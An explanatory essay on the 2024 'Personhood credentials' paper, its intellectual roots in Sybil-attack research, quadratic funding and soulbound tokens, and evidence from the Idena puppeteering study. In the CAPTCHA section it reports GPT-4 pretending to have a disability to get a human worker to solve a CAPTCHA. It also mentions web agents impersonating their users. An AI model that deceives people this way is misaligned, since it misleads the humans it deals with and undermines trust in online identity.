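# Personhood credentials: the 2024 paper, its roots in the RadicalxChange and Ethereum circle, and its critics

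## Where the idea came from and who carried it into the 2024 paper

A personhood credential is a digital token that lets people show a website that they are human without saying who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) argued for such tokens. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford, MIT and various smaller organisations. They feared that AI would make fake people online cheap and convincing, and that websites would respond with identity checks that destroy anonymity. In their scheme, an issuer, such as a government, company or community, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and grants one credential. A service provider (any website or app) can then ask for proof of a credential without learning anything else about its holder.

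The ideas behind personhood credentials are older than the worry about AI. Some come from academic cryptography in the 1980s. Others come from people who design voting and funding systems for blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly), including a circle around the blockchain Ethereum and the RadicalxChange Foundation. Members of that circle have also criticised systems that give each person a single credential.

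### Sybil attacks, anonymous credentials and proof of personhood

In a Sybil attack, one actor gains undue influence over a system by posing as many users. John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, described the problem in 2002 for peer-to-peer networks, where computers connect directly and no central authority keeps a register of members. He argued that without such an authority, an attacker can practically always pass off one machine as many. Online polls and review sites have the same weakness, since opening a new account takes very little money or effort.

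A register of names would help, but everyone would lose their anonymity. The cryptographer David Chaum spent much of the 1980s on ways to avoid that loss. One of them, the blind signature, works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip of paper inside, and a bank signs the outside without opening it, which copies the signature onto the slip. When the slip comes back later, the bank recognises its own signature but cannot tell which customer brought that envelope. Chaum did the same with numbers. By 1985 he had sketched a system in which people use a different pseudonym with each organisation but can still show one organisation a proof from another. Cryptographers call such a proof an anonymous credential. Its holder can prove one statement, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

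Many later designs use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, someone convinces a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The other person then says whether he swapped them. They repeat this many times, and someone who was only guessing would get twenty rounds right less than once in a million tries. The friend becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour. Similarly, the holder of a personhood credential could prove that she has a secret key matching an entry on the issuer's list without showing which entry.

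Cryptography alone cannot tell an issuer of anonymous credentials whether today's applicant came yesterday under another name. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed the "pseudonym party", where everyone who wants a pseudonym turns up in person at the same hour. Because a person can be in only one place at a time, each guest leaves with exactly one token, and nobody has to show a document. The method is inconvenient, and if several towns hold parties at once, the organizers in each have to trust the others to count their guests honestly. But it can show that someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are, whereas a passport does both. Adler and colleagues write that their credentials "largely coincide" with Ford and Strauss's accountable pseudonyms.

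Maria Borge, Ford and four co-authors coined the term "proof of personhood" in a 2017 paper on cryptocurrencies. They chose the name to contrast with proof of work and proof of stake, the two usual ways of sharing out power on a blockchain. Proof of work gives the most influence to whoever has the most computing power, and proof of stake gives it to whoever holds the most coins. Proof of personhood would give each human an equal share. The term now covers any method of checking that each account belongs to a different human.

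### Why the Ethereum and RadicalxChange circle needed it

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, listed a "unique identity system" among the open problems for cryptocurrencies as early as 2014. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, published the book *Radical Markets* with Eric Posner in 2018 and then founded RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes new rules for voting, property and public funding. Puja Ohlhaver, an independent researcher, has written with both men on digital identity. They were interested in telling people apart because the funding rule that Buterin and Weyl worked out with Zoë Hitzig, then at Harvard, fails badly without a way to do so.

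The rule addresses the free-rider problem. Suppose a hundred neighbours would all enjoy a park. If each gives only as long as another dollar brings her personally a dollar's worth of park, giving stops far too early, because at that point another dollar would still be worth a hundred dollars to the neighbourhood as a whole. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a sponsor top up the gifts, so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what people give it:

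F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the gifts of n different people and F is what the project gets. A lone donor's gift gets no top-up, since squaring its square root gives the original amount. If a hundred donors give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. The three called this "quadratic finance", but it is now usually called quadratic funding. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyzes how far a sponsor's limited budget spoils the result.

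Under the formula, if a hundred donors give equally, one more cent from any of them adds about a dollar to the project, so each has a reason to keep giving. A donor stops when another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to her, because her share of the sum of square roots is one hundredth. Across all hundred donors, those benefits add up to exactly one dollar, so the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to the neighbourhood and funding is at the efficient level. The proof assumes that donors ignore the cost of the top-up. Buterin and colleagues concede that if donors expect to pay for it through taxes, the rule underfunds projects, though often less severely than plain giving does.

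All of this depends on the gifts coming from different people. A single gift of $100 yields $100, but the same $100 sent as $1 from each of 100 fake accounts yields $10,000. Someone who splits a fixed sum equally over n accounts multiplies the payout by n, and if the project she funds just pays into her own bank account, she keeps the difference.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's model assumes that the system can tell citizens apart, but they also worked out what happens when it cannot. They took a cautious version of the rule in which the quadratic formula counts for a tenth of the payout and ordinary, unmatched giving for the other nine tenths. They calculated that a person who poses as 20 donors of x dollars each pays 20x and gets back 40x. This understates the return because it leaves out the unmatched nine tenths, which add another 18x. With those included, even two accounts make a profit.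 If nobody controls fraud, they wrote, the rule "simply cannot get off the ground". They thought the most clearly necessary remedy was an effective system of identity verification, backed by audits of small groups that draw large sums. They added that fraud can wreck nearly any broadly democratic system, including one-person-one-vote.

Proof of personhood leaves a second weakness, because distinct, real people can still collude. In the 2018 paper's example, the 100 members of a cartel each put in $1,000 and, under the same cautious version of the rule, share $1,000,000. The paper offers the temptation to cheat the cartel as some reassurance. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 still collects $9,801, which leaves her $801 better off than if she had paid. The paper nevertheless calls collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for its rule, and much of the circle's later work on identity starts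 from this problem.

### The people in between

Hitzig is the clearest link between the two literatures. Six years after the funding paper, she was one of three corresponding authors on *Personhood credentials*.

Divya Siddarth, one of the 2024 paper's 15 primary authors, had already reviewed related systems in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020). In these systems, users establish one another's identity by vouching, voting and interpreting, without an official register. The review's central question was "Who verifies the verifier?" Siddarth and her colleagues noted that engineers had long thought Sybil attacks impossible to prevent in peer-to-peer identity systems, and credited the success of cryptocurrencies with inspiring a new wave of attempts.

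Paula Berman, the review's corresponding author, was then at Democracy Earth, a group that works on digital voting. She later became chief operating officer of RadicalxChange, and she held that post when she helped to study Idena, a blockchain whose users prove they are distinct people by solving puzzles at the same moment, in a kind of online pseudonym party. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found that "puppeteers" had paid for control of many accounts that real people had verified. Its acknowledgments thank Weyl and Buterin, who had worked with Ohlhaver on a different approach to identity. Their 2022 paper, *Decentralized Society*, proposed "soulbound" tokens, which record a person's memberships and commitments and which nobody can sell.

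Shrey Jain, another corresponding author of the 2024 paper, worked at Microsoft, as did Weyl. In 2023, Jain wrote "Plural Publics" with Weyl, RadicalxChange's founder, and Siddarth, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The circle uses "plural" to describe a society of many overlapping groups in which none dominates.

Jain and Hitzig then turned to deception in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), written with Mishkin. The paper starts from the observation that people understand a message by knowing its context: who sent it, where, when, how and why. Most of this is clear face to face. Each new medium has removed some of this context, and people have found ways to restore it, from seals on clay tablets to the disclaimers that American radio hosts read out more often after Orson Welles's fictional Martian invasion of 1938. People have "contextual confidence" when they can both identify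 a message's true context and keep the message from spreading outside it. Generative AI threatens both abilities. A cloned voice on the telephone misleads people about who is calling, and a political bot hides who wants its message spread.

On this account, deception depends more on false context than on false content. A true statement can deceive if a thousand invented people appear to endorse it, and a detector for AI-written text will miss bots that only repost what humans wrote. The 2024 paper cites such bots as a reason not to rely on these detectors. Its appendix on "trustworthy" interaction also cites *Contextual Confidence* for the questions a user needs answered, starting with who they are interacting with.

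The two papers differ on anonymity. Jain and colleagues treated digital identity as a way to override the pseudonymity common on the internet, though they wanted to keep some spaces free of identity systems. They objected to schemes that depend on one central issuer, such as the Indian government's Aadhaar and the private project Worldcoin, and looked instead to attestations from workplaces, universities and friends. Because AI could fake such attestations or help people collude over them, they wanted systems to give less weight to people vouching from within the same social circle. Ten months later, Jain and Hitzig were defending a credential that keeps pseudonymity and shows only that a person is there. They still wanted more than one issuer. But the definition of a personhood credential doesn't include discounting people who belong to the same circle, an idea that also appears in *Decentralized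 Society* as a correction to quadratic funding.

When the paper came out in August 2024, Steven Adler, the third corresponding author, worked at OpenAI. Hitzig was at OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows, and Jain was at Microsoft.

### What the paper trail supports

The 2024 paper cites this earlier work less than these friendships might suggest. It cites the 2020 review once, as a guide to systems in which people vouch for one another. It cites the Idena study only for the size of Idena's membership, several thousand in April 2022, and does not mention the study's finding about puppeteers. It cites Buterin's 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood twice, both times on hardware: a hostile government could keep the devices out of its country, and outsiders can hardly verify that a proprietary scanner has no back door. It does not cite *Decentralized Society*, "Plural Publics" or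 the quadratic funding paper, although the last two share authors with it.

The paper's acknowledgments name Weyl, but also some seventy other people, including Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose criticism of digital driver's licences the paper cites. The paper gives fuller thanks to Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the iris-scanning system World ID, for explaining how proof-of-personhood systems work.

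The authors also declined to use the circle's term, "proof of personhood". They explain in a footnote that proof-of-personhood systems are often designed around particular aims, such as handing out a cryptocurrency or votes in an online organisation. Such systems often try to make each person unique worldwide, sometimes by scanning bodies. A personhood credential needs uniqueness only within one issuer, which could be a single state that gives a credential to everyone with a tax number. Given this difference in design, it would be too cynical to see the new name only as a way to avoid association with cryptocurrency.

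Several people worked both in the RadicalxChange and Ethereum circle and on the 2024 paper, and they brought to it a problem they knew well, which is that any system that counts people needs a way to tell them apart. This overlap is not enough to call the paper a RadicalxChange project. None of its 32 authors lists an affiliation with the RadicalxChange Foundation or the Ethereum Foundation, although a few worked for other blockchain organisations, such as the Mina Foundation and the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The missing citations do not prove indifference to the circle's ideas. Jain and Siddarth had written with Weyl, so they very probably knew *Decentralized Society* and left it out because it answers a different question.

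The paper cites much more work from academic cryptography, including four of Chaum's papers, the original work on zero-knowledge proofs, and two practical systems for anonymous credentials, Idemix and U-Prove. The method that would stop someone from using a credential twice on the same site descends from Chaum's electronic cash of the 1980s, where it kept people from spending a digital coin twice.

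The remaining root is work on digital-identity standards. Manu Sporny of Digital Bazaar, another primary author, is the first-named editor of Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for putting driving licences, degrees and passports into a form that software can check. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on this standard, and they present their proposal alongside the European Union's planned digital wallets. They single out one existing scheme, the Person Credential issued by the provincial government of British Columbia, as particularly relevant.

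## The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues compare their proposal with the internet they expect if nothing changes, where websites demand passports to keep out fake users, rather than with the internet of 2024, where anyone could open an account under any name and most sites stayed usable. When they wrote, China's police ministry and internet regulator had just proposed a national system for tying online activity to legal identities. Compared with such identity checks, a personhood credential protects anonymity. Their argument therefore depends on whether AI will make today's defences fail, and whether the credential would do better.

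### Why existing defences may fail

Fake accounts are an old problem. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. But convincing fakes used to need human labour, which limited their number and quality. Adler and colleagues expect AI to remove that limit. It is getting harder to distinguish from people in how it writes, looks, sounds and behaves on websites. It is also getting cheaper, and anyone can download capable models and run them where no company monitors for misuse.

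Evidence that people cannot recognise AI has grown since then. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download, also passed. Judges chose ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, which suggests they were not just guessing. The newer models did not pass reliably without the persona instructions, but someone who runs fake accounts can write such instructions.

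Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which followed Turing's original instructions more closely. Only one participant mistook the model for a human. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the stricter rules. Results also depend on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data. In a test among rock climbers that it also mentions, a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about the bodily side of climbing. For the problem of fake accounts, the more lenient tests are probably the better guide, since hardly anyone questions a stranger who has posted a restaurant review.

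AI systems can also act like users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that web agents, programs that operate a browser for someone, often impersonate that person in a way the website cannot detect. The number of accounts AI already runs is much less certain. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for counting them across platforms, so their forecast of an internet overrun by fakes is based more on what AI can do than on measurements of what it has done.

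*Personhood credentials* then reviews the defences that websites already have. CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to read warped letters or rotate a picture, rely on tasks that people can do and software cannot. Bots have long got around them by paying a human a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzle. In one test GPT-4, which could not process images at the time, pretended to have a disability so that a suspicious worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Newer models can solve many of the puzzles themselves, and harder puzzles would shut out people as well as bots. Filters that look for unnatural browsing have the same weakness, because agents are learning to browse like people.

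Fees make fake accounts more expensive, but they drive away poor users while profitable fraudsters can afford them. Checking for a valid credit card without charging it does little, because fraudsters can use virtual cards. Phone numbers and email addresses are easy to collect in bulk, and companies can use them to track people from site to site. A selfie with a driving licence gives a website much more personal information than it needs, and AI can now fake both the face and the licence. Criminals can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

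Detectors of AI-made content look for signs such as watermarks, hidden patterns that a model adds to its output, but people who run an open model can delete the watermarking code. Even a perfect detector would miss bots that only repost what humans wrote. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Alice has an AI pick out real people's posts that suit her politics, and her network of accounts reposts them. In another, Bob is an honest caller who can no longer speak fluently and uses an AI version of his own voice, so companies that screen for AI callers keep flagging him as a scammer.

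### How a credential works

A better proof of personhood must be hard to obtain in quantity, unlike a phone number, and reveal very little, unlike a passport. Adler and colleagues turn these aims into two requirements. Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer. Under unlinkable pseudonymity, a user has a separate pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The authors do not endorse any particular system, and they disagree about which would be best.

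The issuer can catch repeat applicants by relying on an existing ID that is hard to get twice, such as a passport or a tax number. It only has to record which numbers people have enrolled with, not which credential each person received.

An issuer can instead take a biometric measurement, such as an iris or fingerprint scan, and compare it with those of earlier applicants. Nearly everyone can provide one, but the issuer has to handle sensitive data, and outsiders have to trust its scanners. A third method is a web of trust, in which verified members vouch for newcomers. Friends can confirm that someone exists, but they may not know if she has already enrolled through a different group of friends. Issuers can also combine these methods.

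Suppose Ana enrols with her passport. Her phone generates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list. The secret key stays on the phone. When she joins a forum, the phone puts the secret key and the forum's name through a hash function, which turns them into a code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from:

nullifier = hash(secret key, service name)

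The phone sends this nullifier to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof that Ana has the secret key for some public key on the issuer's list and that she computed the nullifier from that secret key. Without the second part of the proof, she could invent a new nullifier every time. The forum checks the proof, confirms that the nullifier is new, and opens an account.

If Ana tries to sign up again, the same key and site name give the same nullifier, so the forum can refuse her without knowing who she is. When she joins a bookshop's website, the different site name gives a nullifier that looks unrelated. Even if the forum, the bookshop and the issuer pooled their records, they could not match the two nullifiers to each other or to any key in the issuer's long list of public keys. A site that wants to allow three accounts per person could have the phone include a number from one to three in the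 hash.

The credential does not stop other kinds of tracking. Websites may still recognise Ana by her browser, and if the issuer's list has only ten people on it, the credential gives her little anonymity.

People also lose phones, and thieves copy keys. If the issuer has no record of which public key is Ana's, it cannot tell which one to cancel when she reports a theft. Adler and colleagues therefore suggest that credentials expire quickly, or that holders regularly prove they are still the person who enrolled.

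### Several issuers, one credential from each

Adler and colleagues prefer "bounded" credentials, where several issuers each give a person one, which limits how many a person can hold in total. If issuers handed out credentials without limit, no issuer would have much power or need to know much about anyone, but a fraudster could collect hundreds. If a single issuer gave everyone one credential, cheating would be hardest, but people who distrusted that issuer would have no alternative.

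Each website then decides which issuers to accept. Suppose a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential. One person can hold at most five accounts, so anyone who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from at least 200 people. The real number may well be higher, because few people will qualify with every issuer. If two states each give credentials only to their own residents, for example, hardly anyone can get both. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other for duplicates, if they found a private enough way to do it. Credentials will probably be expensive to buy, because someone who sells hers cannot get another from the same issuer.

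This calculation assumes that all five issuers enforce their limits. If one is careless or corrupt, a fraudster can get all 1,000 credentials from it, however strict the other four are. Websites therefore have a reason to accept only a few well-run issuers, which would bring back some of the concentration of power that bounded credentials are meant to prevent.

Whether a site can accept five accounts per person also depends on how it uses them. Four extra accounts may not matter much in a forum debate, but under quadratic funding a donor with five accounts could multiply her payout by five, so bounded credentials would not be enough there.

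### What credentials would be good for

Adler and colleagues claim three main benefits. The most direct is fewer sockpuppets, or accounts for people who don't exist. A social network could label accounts that have a credential, rank them higher, or let users hide accounts without one. AI-written posts would remain, which the authors accept because many automated accounts are harmless. A user could still have an AI choose posts for her, but she could no longer repost them from a thousand verified accounts.

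Credentials would also make bans easier to enforce. Today a banned user can often return with a new email address and a different internet connection. If the site required a credential, her new account would have the same nullifier as the banned one. The same check could limit free trials to one per person or slow down ticket touts.

However, quick expiry would weaken these bans. If a user gets a new key whenever she renews her credential, her nullifier changes and she can return to the site despite the ban. If she keeps the old key, a thief who has copied it can keep using it. Issuers would have to choose between lasting bans and protection from theft, or store more information about their users.

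The remaining benefit concerns AI agents that openly present themselves as AI but claim to act for a person who does not exist. In the paper's example, a marketplace called TradeHub lets users' AI assistants post listings and haggle but cannot tell which assistants have a real user. With a credential, a person could vouch for her agent without giving her name, and TradeHub could suspend her if the agent misbehaved.

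Adler and colleagues also argue from economics that people with trustworthy agents will want to vouch for them, so others will learn to suspect agents that nobody vouches for. This suspicion is fair only if honest people can easily get a credential.

They acknowledge that some websites will need to know exactly whom an agent works for, and that anyone suing over harm it caused will need a name. Tobin South, one of the paper's primary authors, and colleagues have since proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that a website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for what it is doing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which South also worked on, recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent, so that agents no longer have to pass as their users. These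 tokens provide more accountability than a personhood credential, but less privacy. They could identify the user by a pseudonym like Ana's, though the token's issuer would then have to be unable to trace it to her.

A personhood credential doesn't prove that a human is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI and have it run a romance scam. They reply that one profile will do less damage than many run in parallel, and that the site can permanently ban the scammer once it catches him.

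This reply is strong where deception needs many accounts, as in faking public opinion. It is weaker for scams, because an AI with one account can talk to thousands of people at once unless the site also limits how many messages each account can send. A site that wants to stop people from handing their accounts to an AI would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, and the authors expect behavioural filters to become less reliable. Puppeteers like those on Idena might also pay people for their verified accounts.

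Several of the paper's policy proposals would make sense even without credentials. Adler and colleagues want standards bodies to re-examine their rules for checking identity remotely. NIST, the US standards agency, still suggested in its guidance that applicants be asked to move their heads to show that a video was live, which AI-generated faces can now do. Adler and colleagues also want better measurements of fake accounts, and a way for websites to check what an AI agent is and what it may do.

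"Personhood credentials" proposes credential pilot projects that build on driving licences and passports. It suggests that websites accept a credential wherever they now ask for identification but do not need a name, and that governments use credentials in public consultations like the one that bots flooded in 2017. It leaves open whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified pseudonyms on the same site.

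### Can AI defeat the scheme?

Adler and colleagues based the design on their claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break state-of-the-art cryptography. No machine can yet pass for an applicant in person at a passport office. But they also allow issuers to enrol people remotely, because anyone with a passport must once have gone through an in-person check to get it. That works if the passport has a chip whose digital signature the issuer can verify. Many American identity cards have no such chip, so a remote issuer often has to rely on a photo or video. AI can fake these, so the resulting credential would be no better than the selfie checks it should replace.

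The assumption about cryptography has looked less secure since November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. One of Anthropic's AI models discovered the attack. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack needs a large quantum computer and that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the current standards, though they expect the attack to improve.

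A separate set of discoveries may matter more, but the details are secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Officials did not consider the weaknesses an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the systems, but said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

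NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in those standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that this statement names no vulnerable algorithms and seems to cover only the published research.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) examined a list of methods that the US National Security Agency wants operators to find in their systems. The list includes common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, and "pairing-based cryptography", which many zero-knowledge proofs use. Valsorda inferred from the list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

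Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on December 6 the foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. It urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money but considered ordinary Ethereum wallets safe. Those wallets also use a 256-bit elliptic curve, which suggests that the weakness may be narrower than Valsorda feared.

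The warning is relevant to personhood credentials because Tornado Cash works much like Ana's login. Its users prove in zero knowledge that they made one of the deposits on a list, and a nullifier stops them from withdrawing the same deposit twice. If an attacker could forge such proofs in a credential system, he could claim to be on the issuer's list as often as he liked, using a new nullifier each time. The credential limit would fail, and websites could not tell his accounts from real ones.

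Anonymity could also fail if an attacker could calculate Ana's secret key from her public key. He could then compute her nullifier for every website and link all her accounts, including old ones. By forging signatures, he could enrol with passports that no state had issued.

Other parts of the system look safe so far. In-person checks do not depend on cryptography, and none of the public findings concerns hash functions, which produce the nullifiers. Some zero-knowledge proofs, such as zk-STARKs, also rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. But NIST's reassurance covers only part of what a credential system needs, because its post-quantum standards deal with key exchange and signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs.

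AI can also find mistakes in software whose underlying mathematics is sound. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) described how their AI auditor found a bug in a library for OpenVM, a system for producing zero-knowledge proofs. The bug let a dishonest user forge the results of pairing calculations in programs that used the library. The developers have fixed it.

Adler and colleagues stated their assumption more carefully in a footnote, writing only that nobody knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. That may still be true of the problems behind newer methods, and an issuer could switch to those methods as old credentials expire. Switching would block new forgeries, but it could not restore the anonymity of someone whose old accounts an attacker had already linked.

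## The case for many social ties over one credential per person

Even with sound cryptography and honest issuers, a personhood credential shows a website only that a distinct human enrolled. It does not show whether she acts independently or what she has in common with the people voting or donating alongside her. In *Decentralized Society* (May 2022), Ohlhaver and colleagues argued that most of the uses they cared about depend on this missing information. They wanted people to establish who they are through their ties to many communities.

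### Identity built from memberships

The proposal's building block is the soulbound token. A university could issue one to each graduate, and a conference to everyone who attended. The tokens sit in a blockchain account called a "Soul". In the basic version, anyone can see them and the issuer can revoke them, but the holder cannot sell them. Nobody checks that each person has only one Soul, but a new account would have no history, so there would be little reason to trust it with a loan or a vote.

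If nobody can transfer the tokens, someone who loses the secret key to her account needs a way to get back into that account. One existing remedy is to choose "guardians", a majority of whom can assign the account a new key. But guardians may die, fall out with the owner or lose touch, and if they know each other they can conspire to take the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues proposed relying on the owner's communities instead. The system would pick some of these communities at random, and members from a large enough majority of them would have to confirm, in conversation or in person, that she is the owner.

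The same procedure would discourage people from selling their accounts. A seller could go back to her colleagues and her church, recover the account and leave the buyer with nothing, so buyers would not pay much.

The three authors doubted that proof of personhood could stop Sybil attacks by itself. Unless most people on the planet have registered, they wrote, an attacker can recruit unregistered people who have no interest in the system. These "mercenaries" are human but cost the attacker only a little more than bots. The authors still saw some use for proof of personhood, and suggested that it could be one of the tokens a Soul holds.

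### Discounting people who act together

Memberships could also help with collusion, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had left unsolved in quadratic funding. Suppose 16 people give $1 each to a project. Under the plain rule, the project receives:

(16 × √1)² = $256

If all 16 work for the same company and already act together, the simplest correction in *Decentralized Society* adds up their gifts before taking the square root:

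(√16)² = $16

The project gets only what the donors gave, and the sponsor adds nothing. If eight of them work for one company and eight for another, the project gets:

(√8 + √8)² = $32

With groups of equal size, the payout is the sum of the gifts times the number of groups, so for four groups of four the payout would be $64.

The sponsor tops up donations because individual donors ignore what their gifts do for other people. Members of a group that acts as one already consider each other's benefits, so the group needs no more encouragement than a single donor. If people coordinate perfectly within their group and not at all outside it, this discount brings funding back to the efficient level.

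Real people belong to several groups and cooperate only partly. The paper's general formula splits each gift equally among the donor's groups, which opens a loophole. Suppose 15 of the 16 colleagues also start a chess club. Half of each member's dollar now counts with the company and half with the club, while the remaining colleague's dollar counts entirely with the company:

(√8.5 + √7.5)² ≈ $31.97

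The club has almost doubled the payout, although the colleagues are no more independent than before. The authors presented the formula as a first attempt that "doubtless has vulnerabilities". They also expected some people to hide memberships that reduce their influence, and some conferences to hand out tokens in exchange for bribes.

Another method in the paper, pairwise matching, needs no tokens because it uses the gifts themselves to work out who acts together. The more often two people fund the same projects, the less the sponsor adds when they do so again, and no pair can draw more than a fixed sum, 2M. A group of N fake accounts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so it can take at most M(N² − N). If M is $1, 100 fake accounts can take at most $9,900 in total. Under the plain rule, they could take that much from a single project with gifts of $1 each, and more with larger gifts. But the cap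 still grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so a sponsor would still want to stop one person from opening a hundred.

### The cost to privacy

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, thought the approach dangerous. The title of White (2022), *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*, quotes the standard *Decentralized Society* set for itself, which she called "an awfully low bar". Blockchains keep records indefinitely, and Ethereum already lets people send tokens to strangers without their consent. A recipient could never get rid of a soulbound token, even if it contained their home address or intimate pictures.

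Buterin had suggested on a podcast that tokens could record unpaid loans, so that borrowers could not hide their debts from the next lender. White found this fairly harmless, since borrowers would agree to it when they took out the loan. His next example was criminal records. Checking someone's record now takes time and money, which limits how often people do it. If proving a clean record were quick and nearly free, clubs, conferences and even video games might start to require it. White expected this to widen the gulf between people with convictions and everyone else.

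According to White, Buterin replied that zero-knowledge proofs could hide a token's contents, sender and recipient. *Decentralized Society* had already conceded that putting every token on a public blockchain could reveal too much, and suggested storing the data elsewhere and letting people prove single facts about it. These measures address the worry about public records well, but they don't help someone with a conviction, who loses out once others can demand proof about it, however little else the proof reveals.

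Privacy also conflicts with the discounts. If people alone decide which memberships to reveal, they can hide the ones that would reduce their influence. The authors acknowledged this conflict but did not resolve it. Personhood credentials avoid the conflict because they record no relationships.

### What happened on Idena

The month *Decentralized Society* came out, the Idena blockchain was in a crisis that bore out the paper's warning about mercenaries. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver and colleagues followed Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Its founders wanted each person to have one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, users worldwide had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles, so even a very quick person might manage only two accounts, or in rare cases three. Each puzzle showed a series of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story.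 Users made the puzzles themselves from random pairs of words, and the answer that a large majority chose counted as correct.

Idena also had a defence against account sales. It locked up a fifth of an account's rewards, and withdrawing them ended the account's verified status. A seller who still knew the secret key could therefore take the money and leave the buyer with a worthless account. The buyer would also have to get the account through the next round of puzzles.

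According to the study, no bots got through. But as Idena grew to 6,000 accounts over its first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one operator held all their keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who solved the puzzles for pay in local currency. Some operators had altered Idena's software so that the people using it never saw their keys. The study calls this puppeteering.

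An account's median reward was $14 per round for at most half an hour's work, though it sometimes fell to about $2. The authors estimated median earnings at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay the local wage and keep the rest. Idena put watermarks on the puzzles to alert puppets, but this had little effect.

In March 2021, Idena made pools visible by letting many accounts join under one operator. This also made pools cheaper to run, because the operator no longer needed separate software for each account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. Researchers traced payments between all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and found that they belonged to 23 entities. In May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The largest three had about 19% of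 accounts and 24% of rewards.

Blockchain records can show that one operator controls many accounts, but not what the people who verified them had agreed to. Some may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. Operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people. For the rest, the authors relied on indirect signs. They found nobody advertising an honest key-keeping service and no participants complaining about one, and the known operators worked in countries with weak legal protection. It is reasonable to infer exploitation from these signs, but the 40% figure is better evidence of concentrated control than of exploitation.

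The study distinguishes between filtering out bots and filtering out humans who act like bots. Idena's puzzles were designed to filter out bots, but they could not detect someone who passed the test and then let an operator decide what her account did. If one operator controlled 500 such accounts, they would count as 500 voters. The study therefore concludes that stopping Sybil attacks and stopping collusion are fundamentally the same problem.

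Idena was small, with a peak of 15,778 accounts, and it paid people to verify themselves. A personhood credential pays nothing, so a puppeteer would need some other way to profit, such as reselling tickets or spreading propaganda. Mikhail Nikulin, one of the study's authors, founded Idena, and he and Berman both held its tokens. Their interest in Idena is a reason for caution about the claim that bots never got through, but less of a reason to doubt the puppeteering, because that embarrassed Idena.

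The claim about bots also covers only the period up to May 2022. The authors warned that newer AI models might learn to solve the puzzles, and in August 2022 Idena began adding noise to the pictures to confuse image-recognition software. Today's models interpret images much better, so they can probably solve the puzzles. If so, a puppeteer on Idena would no longer need to pay anyone.

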